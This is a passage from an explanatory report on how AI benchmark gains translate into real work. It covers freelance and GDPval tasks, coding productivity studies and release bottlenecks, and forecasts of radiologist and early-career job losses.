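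The completeness of the instructions explains even less of the difference between the benchmarks' results, because both supply everything the worker needs. It matters more when comparing either benchmark with a real job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham think complete briefs are more realistic for freelancers, who normally know little about a client's business, than for office staff.

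The time and tools given to the AI systems also affected their scores on the Index. When the Index launched, they had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise the work before delivery. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes, though probably not most of it. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the developers had already extended the time limit and added software.

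### What a failure costs

As in the earlier example of a 27-hour task, a professional who tries the AI first has to check its work and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time for GDPval's tasks:

expected time = AI time + checking time + (1 − w) × human time

A task took people 404 minutes on average, and checking the AI's work took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If a professional tries GPT-5 first, checks its output and does the task themselves in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which makes them only 1.12 times as fast. With the same times, an AI has to win more than about 28% of comparisons to save any time. A 74% win rate gives a speed-up of about 1.85, and even a perfect AI would give only about 3.6, because checking would still take 109 minutes.

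The formula treats usable losses as work that must be completely redone, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors. Experts rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and one such error could cost more than many successes save.

By the same calculation, trying the AI first would save about 4.4 hours per Index project at a 15.8% success rate, more than the roughly 3.1 hours per task saved at GDPval's 74%. An Index project takes a person 28.9 hours, and evaluators spent only 11.4 minutes on each judgement because bad work was easy to spot. The Index figure is too high, because a real client has no finished professional version to compare the AI's work with, and checking will take longer as the work improves.

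AI attempts could still cost more than they save. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Projects cost $633 on average, so a 15.8% success rate would save about $100 per attempt, less than the $150 maximum. Most attempts cost less than that, but the successful projects may also be worth less than average. Manus completed about six projects worth $1,720 in total, or roughly $290 each.

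### Epoch AI's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) introduced a collection of Epoch AI's own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, for testing AI. Unlike GDPval's tasks, these require the system to gather much of the context itself. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. In the November test of six models, including their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong found that none met the standard for employees.

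A score of 65% does not mean that the AI could do 65% of the jobs. A research plan with two-thirds of what it needs still goes back to its author, and under a pass-or-fail rule like the Index's it would probably score zero. That may be why the finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". A system could meet such a standard when given a full brief and still fall short when it has to work out the brief itself. Epoch AI is one small research organisation judging work by its own standards, so its result may not carry over to other employers. Still, one of its researchers had earlier tried to automate their own job, and the attempt failed on every task.

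### EconEvals and the mismatch between benchmarks and jobs

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a central reason AI's economic impact is unclear is that benchmarks don't match the work people do. The researchers cite an estimate that mathematics, coding and similar topics take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, although the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. Even GDPval covers fewer than 5% of US occupations. Their alternative, EconEvals, draws on real chatbot conversations and on requests that AI wrote in the role of a worker. It can supply test questions for all 1,016 occupations in the US Department of Labor's database. They estimate that these questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

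They also estimated how much time AI could save on each task by having a language model play a worker who goes through the task step by step with a chatbot. For a restaurant host taking reservations, an older method that rates each task as a whole predicted a saving of 80% to 100%. The step-by-step method predicted at most 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list. In 46.6% of occupations, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and proprietary systems.

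This evidence supports slow adoption as an explanation, whereas Wan and colleagues emphasise mismatched benchmarks. Of 7,159 tasks where they predict that AI would save at least a quarter of the time, 79.4% showed little or no use of Claude. If AI could already save time on thousands of tasks and people weren't using it, the delay would be in adoption, and better benchmarks would not shorten it. Mismatched benchmarks can mislead forecasters about which jobs AI can help with, but they don't stop anyone from using it. Some of the unused potential may not exist, because a language model estimated the savings and no worker tested them. Some may already be in use through other companies' products. The estimates may also understate what current agents could do, because they cover only chatbots and the models Wan and colleagues scored were mostly from 2025.

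### What a forecaster may infer from saturation

GDPval was already the closer of the two to saturation in February. If it saturates, a forecaster can infer that AI writes documents to a professional standard when it has a complete brief and the right files. Multiplying the score by the $3 trillion a year that people in the 44 occupations earn would be a mistake, because the 220 tasks that graders scored cover only 208 of 1,470 official task descriptions, about 14%. They leave out meetings, judgement about what to work on, and anything confidential. If such documents take up 12 hours of a 40-hour week, even the maximum speed-up of 3.6 would save less than nine hours. Brand and Burnham expect a change like the one programmers have been through, in which people spend less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

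If AI saturated the Index, forecasters would learn less about the economy as a whole but more about the work the Index covers. Clients already buy freelance projects separately, so they can switch to AI without reorganising a firm, and a forecaster could expect prices and earnings in those categories to react quickly. Saturation would not show that AI can deal with clients or work in a team, and the Index leaves out most of Upwork's categories.

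Which benchmark to watch also depends on what is being forecast. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields, such as software and chip design, where the best models are worth their price. That is a good argument when forecasting AI companies' revenue, but the broad coverage that Wan and colleagues want is more useful for forecasting employment or growth.

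AI still has far to go on the Index, but perhaps less far than its best score of 15.8% suggests. The odds of the best AI completing a project rose about sevenfold in roughly nine months, and at that pace AI would complete half the projects in early 2027. Part of the rise came from the better equipment used in July, so a later date is more likely.

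## AI coding tools: more code, a smaller rise in released software

Software has to pass several checks before anyone uses it, whereas a freelance client judges a finished file. Programmers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. They submit these as a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to a project, which other programmers review and accept or reject. The team periodically publishes a release, a packaged version for users. Each step leaves a record, so researchers can see how much of AI's gain on tests carries over to products in use.

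### Passed tests and accepted changes

At the end of 2025, the best AI system fixed 80.9% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a fix as correct if it passes automatic tests. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, expect more. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that had already gone into the projects, without knowing which were which. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that pass the tests.

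METR adjusted that estimate for inconsistent reviewers. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes when they reviewed them a second time, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Some rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The results were very similar when METR counted every fix that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

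The AI models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected proposal. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works may fail. METR's maintainers found this for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

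Test scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates. But most of that difference disappears when METR includes only models that were the best of their time, so the study is weak evidence that the deployment gap is growing.

### METR's trials of working programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first randomised trial of whether AI tools save programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for about five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

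The developers believed the opposite. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their error was specifically about AI's effect.

Screen recordings showed that when the developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think AI slowed the developers partly because they knew their projects very well, and because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge. They warned that results might differ with newer tools or less familiar code.

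METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR regards both figures as unreliable and probably too low.

The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. If they submit only the eight shorter tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%. Across all ten, AI cuts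 the total from 56 hours to about 18, a saving of 67%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or trials in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or for none.

The 67% saving in the example might be misleading, because a person without AI might never have thought a 20-hour task worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported value was 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents also put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the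 first trial, which studied different people, had measured a slowdown at around that time.

METR suspects that these answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and both had overstated their gains. The trial probably underestimates the gain and the survey probably overestimates it, and the range between them is wide.

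### A company that doubled its code changes

Company records avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software to businesses, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer.

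The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The share accepted fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests.

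He and colleagues estimated how much of the rise was due to AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% at first and reached roughly 1.5 times its old level as developers used the tools more. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once. Better AI models may have caused it, but so may anything else that affected the whole company, so He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its old level. Two statistical methods that compare users only with people who had not yet started gave smaller average gains of 14% and 18%, but these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

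Conditions at the company were unusually favourable, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. Developers had no spending limit on AI tools, and the average monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. The smaller gain in older repositories is consistent with the slowdown Becker and colleagues found on large, mature projects.

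Reviewers could not keep up. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company turned to automatic review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

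The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring, but the measure would miss defects that take months to surface and code that is hard to maintain.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding tools raised programmers' output, but the gain only partly carried over to the firms' software output or employment. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that a November update, covering 720,542 engineers with data up to August 2026, still supports the view that AI produces code faster than people can read it.

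### From commits to releases and downloads

He and colleagues counted pull requests, which come fairly early in the process, and not finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using public activity by more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, because a current non-user might be using AI privately. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

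| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the programmer | Agents working alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The paper's main result, that AI raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%, comes from the combined column. That column adds up effects on different people, including programmers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others who adopted agents in 2025, so it does not describe any one group. The figure for releases is particularly uncertain because Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero. The calculation also excludes anyone who had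 published nothing in the weeks before adopting a tool, so it misses people whose first release AI made possible.

Part of the rise in commits may not be due to AI, since people tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits by Docker adopters rose 23% in the long run, far less than the 109% rise for adopters of agents that work alongside programmers.

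Demirer and colleagues then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose to about 100,000 in April 2026, from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread. New Chrome extensions also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The researchers measured use by downloads, or by the number of ratings for iPhone apps. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

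Downloads may be flat because the extra apps are poor, or because people have only so much time to find and try new ones. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their data also leave out software that firms write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses, like the product of the company that He and colleagues studied. The flat download figures are therefore much weaker evidence about software in general than about consumer apps.

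### The bottleneck formula

Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in releases. As with the insurance claim described earlier, the steps that AI does not speed up limit the whole process. If coding takes a share s of the time needed for a release and becomes k times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If coding is 30% of the time and becomes five times as fast, the release takes 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.76 of the old time, so the whole process is 1.32 times as fast. The closeness to the 30% rise in releases is a coincidence, because nobody in that study measured the share of time spent coding. The result depends heavily on that share:

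| Coding's share of the time | Coding twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

The 11% figure comes from Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, which cites Software.com's monitoring of 250,000 developers. The median developer wrote code for 52 minutes a day.

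Speeding up coding alone soon adds little to overall speed. If coding takes 30% of the time needed to produce a release, going from five times to ten times as fast at coding raises the overall speed-up only from 1.32 to 1.37 times. An AI model could therefore do much better on a coding benchmark and barely change how often a team publishes a release.

The calculation changes once AI also speeds up review and testing. Each step then has its own share and its own speed-up, and the time left is the sum of each share divided by its speed-up. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time, review and testing 40%, and everything else, such as deciding what to build, the remaining 30%. With coding five times as fast:

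- Review and testing take 20% longer: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.48 + 0.30) ≈ 1.19
- Review and testing are unchanged: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 1.32
- Review and testing are twice as fast: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.20 + 0.30) ≈ 1.79
- Review and testing are five times as fast: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.08 + 0.30) ≈ 2.27

He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, so the first case is realistic for a team that adopts AI for coding and changes nothing else. That figure includes waiting time, so the reviewers' working time may have grown by less.

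The formula assumes that every release needs the same amount of each kind of work. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model in which extra output from one step can partly make up for scarce human effort at the next. They chose its two parameters to fit the effects of autocomplete. If one step's output grows A-fold and human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output grows by a factor of:

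(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. That increase should multiply the number of files changed, the next step, by 1.54, and the measured figure was 1.51. Feeding each result into the following step gives a 9% rise in releases, against a measured 10%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by no more than 59%.

Agents did better at the middle steps than this model predicts. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents helping directly with commits and pull requests, whereas autocomplete only helps people type. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over later steps.

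### What each side takes from the results

Forecasters who expect slow economic effects can cite this evidence without disputing any coding benchmark score. Gains shrank at each step between writing code and reaching users. Programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped or hindered their work, so enthusiastic reports from users are weak evidence. A company with unlimited AI budgets took ten months to double its code changes, and perhaps only half of that increase was due to AI. If gains in finished products are this small in software, where AI is strongest, these forecasters see little reason to expect larger ones in law or medicine soon.

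Forecasters who expect fast effects reply that the tools in these studies are already old. METR's estimates went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI went from reviewing a fifth of pull requests to reviewing most of them, with no rise in reversed changes. These forecasters see review as a temporary bottleneck and expect releases to rise quickly once AI reviews code well.

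Two of these studies disagree about why gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect on early Claude Code users was fairly flat for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so they credit better models. A study by He and colleagues found that gains rose with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model. If better models drive the gains, the next model should bring another rise almost at once, whereas if practice drives them, they will take as long as people need to learn, which makes a longer adoption lag more plausible. Neither study can settle this, because models improved while people were practising. The study by He and colleagues also had only 36 non-users left for comparison after the last release.

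The two sides also differ over how much work will remain for people once AI writes, tests and reviews code. Someone has to decide what to build, persuade customers to try it and take responsibility when it fails. Coding benchmarks do not measure how much time this work takes. If it takes 30% of a software team's time and AI does the rest instantly, the team can become at most 3.3 times as fast. If AI cuts that 30% to 5%, the limit is 20 times. The same formula applies to AI research, where experiments may be a bottleneck.

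## Forecast job losses: radiologists and early-career workers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. AI soon did better on benchmarks. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Later products have beaten radiologists in tests covering hundreds of diseases.

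US hospitals still want more radiologists. In 2025 they offered a record 1,208 training places, 4% more than the year before, and radiology vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, although inflation accounts for most of that rise. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000.

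The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice that went with it. The prediction was about accuracy, and on narrow tests it came true early. The advice also assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once AI was more accurate.

### Why hospitals kept hiring radiologists

AI does worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. A model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data its developers did not use. Most models also answer only one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

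Long before modern AI, software for reading mammograms also helped doctors more in trials than in clinics. US regulators approved it in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics performed 20% more biopsies after adopting the software but detected no more cancer.

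Regulators and insurers also require a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models, but nearly all only assist a licensed doctor, who must read the scan and sign the report. To sell a system that works alone, a company must also show that the system will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has checked, because one software fault could harm many patients at once.

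A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. By the bottleneck formula, instant reading would make these radiologists at most 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.6 times as productive. A reader of the article objected that the other 64% includes meals, as well as teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never do. For someone who spends 60% of the day reading scans, the limit would be 2.5 times. But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average makes some mistakes that people would not. A doctor therefore still has to check each reading.

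Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At one in Vancouver, the change raised radiologists' output by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The typical wait for a report on an emergency patient's X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. Better scanners also contributed, so faster reading doesn't account for the whole increase.

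### When higher productivity adds jobs

The elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. Suppose a new tool lets each worker produce 25% more, wages stay the same, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The cost of each unit falls to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 of its old level, so the price falls by 20%. If e is the elasticity, then:

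quantity sold = 0.8^(−e) = 1.25^e

employment = quantity sold ÷ output per worker = 1.25^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Change in quantity sold | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | none |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

The same tool could therefore reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in another. Employment also depends on how firms and customers split the saving. If firms kept half of it and cut prices by 10%, employment would fall by about 6% even at an elasticity of 1.5. Patients rarely pay for scans directly, so the "price" that fell in radiology was mostly waiting time.

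Benchmark scores don't measure how much demand for a service grows when it gets cheaper. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have been sound if doctors had wanted a fixed number of scans and AI had read them without radiologists.

The calculation applies only while people do some of the work on every unit. Machines make 94% of decisions about whether to remove content at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, so a surge in posts creates few jobs for human moderators.

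### Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI

In August 2025, three Stanford economists reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extend the data to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They use records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers, following the same employers from month to month. They rank occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks and divide them into five groups.

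Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap has grown since 2025, but by less than the change from 13% to 19% suggests, because the 13% came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

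The shortfall in young workers' employment came from reduced hiring. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI left or lost them less often than before. The shortfall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them. Employment did not follow the same pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

This shortfall is too small to show up clearly in national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A gap of 21 percentage points for the workers in those two groups comes to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% over the period, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy.

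They describe the gap as a pattern that AI may or may not have caused. Its size depends heavily on the comparison. These figures compare employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Data and method | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Firms tracked since 2018 | −18 |
| Same firms, allowing for occupations' share of graduates | −9 |
| Firms tracked since 2021 | −19 |
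| Same firms, allowing for share of graduates | −6, not statistically significant |
| Payroll data, 2022 to 2024 only | −13 |
| National census survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2, not statistically significant |

Controlling for education cuts the gap by half or more. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is good at what universities teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it hides a real effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

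The payroll data's disagreement with the national survey is harder to dismiss. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, 19% is better read as an estimate for the payroll company's clients than for the country.

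The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and employment in them was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. However, their relative position had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points further, which the end of the boom alone would not explain.

Other indicators of young people's prospects are mixed. Unemployment among new US graduates had risen 1.6 points to 5.6% by early 2026, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, which thinks AI may be part of the cause. But Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows the shortfall in job advertisements for the most exposed occupations narrowing from 40% in July to 29% in September.

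### Studies that found little or no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on which workplaces had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and journalism, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%.

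Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career staff more than other workplaces did. If chatbots were directly replacing junior workers, the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use should have cut more.

The Danish comparison could miss an effect in several ways. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work, so the comparison group also included AI users. An employer that has not yet adopted AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve. Growing firms may also be quicker to adopt AI, and their growth would hide any jobs that AI replaced. The data are good evidence about the effects of early chatbots but weak evidence about anything later, because they end in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents.

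In the Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole US labour market. They reasoned in a summary for the think tank Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs at greatest risk would have fewer workers. Over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before AI tools were widespread. Occupations' exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a later update with much the same result.

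This is consistent with the payroll study, because a shortfall of about 1% of jobs, confined to the youngest workers, would barely change the national mix of occupations.

In a 2026 study summarised by Karger and colleagues, Davis found that employment in the industries most exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Lower demand for workers normally puts pressure on pay too. However, pay often adjusts slowly, and a firm that stops hiring juniors raises its average wage without giving anyone a rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by looking only at new hires, and found no clear link between young workers' starting pay and exposure to AI.

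A separate review for Brookings finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems right about the cause, but both American payrolls and Danish records show a decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. The dispute is mostly about how large the decline is and how much of it is due to AI.

### Amodei's forecast and the November 2026 figures

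In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. In a June 2026 essay he still thought large and lasting job losses quite possible, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reports a similar warning in November. The forecast cannot be checked if the five-year period restarts with each warning.

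US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The rate fell because 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year, the labour force shrank by a million. If those million people had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. Some will have retired, and nobody knows how many left because of AI.

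If unemployment rose from 4% to 10% in a labour force of about 167 million, about 10 million more people would be unemployed. That is about as many jobs as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to eliminate by 2050. To reach 10% by mid-2030, unemployment would have to rise by about 240,000 people a month. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, AI would add less than 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate by mid-2030.

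Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). A separate monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 by October. Goldman estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend over the same few years, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

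The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. It leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when someone quits, and the payroll study found that reduced hiring was hurting young workers. It may also include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, has suggested that companies are spending the money for these roles on AI whether or not AI does the work.

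Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that no significant effect on the US labour market was visible, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Amodei's forecast could also be right, because McCrory was describing the present.

### Why present calm does not settle the forecast

Low unemployment in 2026 is evidence about the AI systems that firms were using in 2026 and earlier. Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that AI's effect on work is unusually hard to forecast because the technology keeps changing, so a relationship between AI exposure and employment that holds for one generation of systems may not hold for the next.

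Jobs in an occupation can increase for years as AI improves and then disappear. If a tool did nine tenths of the work, making workers ten times as productive and cutting prices to a tenth, a demand elasticity of 1.5 would imply about 3.2 times as many jobs, though demand is unlikely to stay that elastic after such a price cut. If AI then learned to do the remaining tenth, employment would fall to zero. Record demand for radiologists therefore does not show that their jobs are safe from an AI that needs no doctor.

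Job losses from automation also tend to come in recessions. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady while the economy grew and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers if it eventually raises productivity by 15%.

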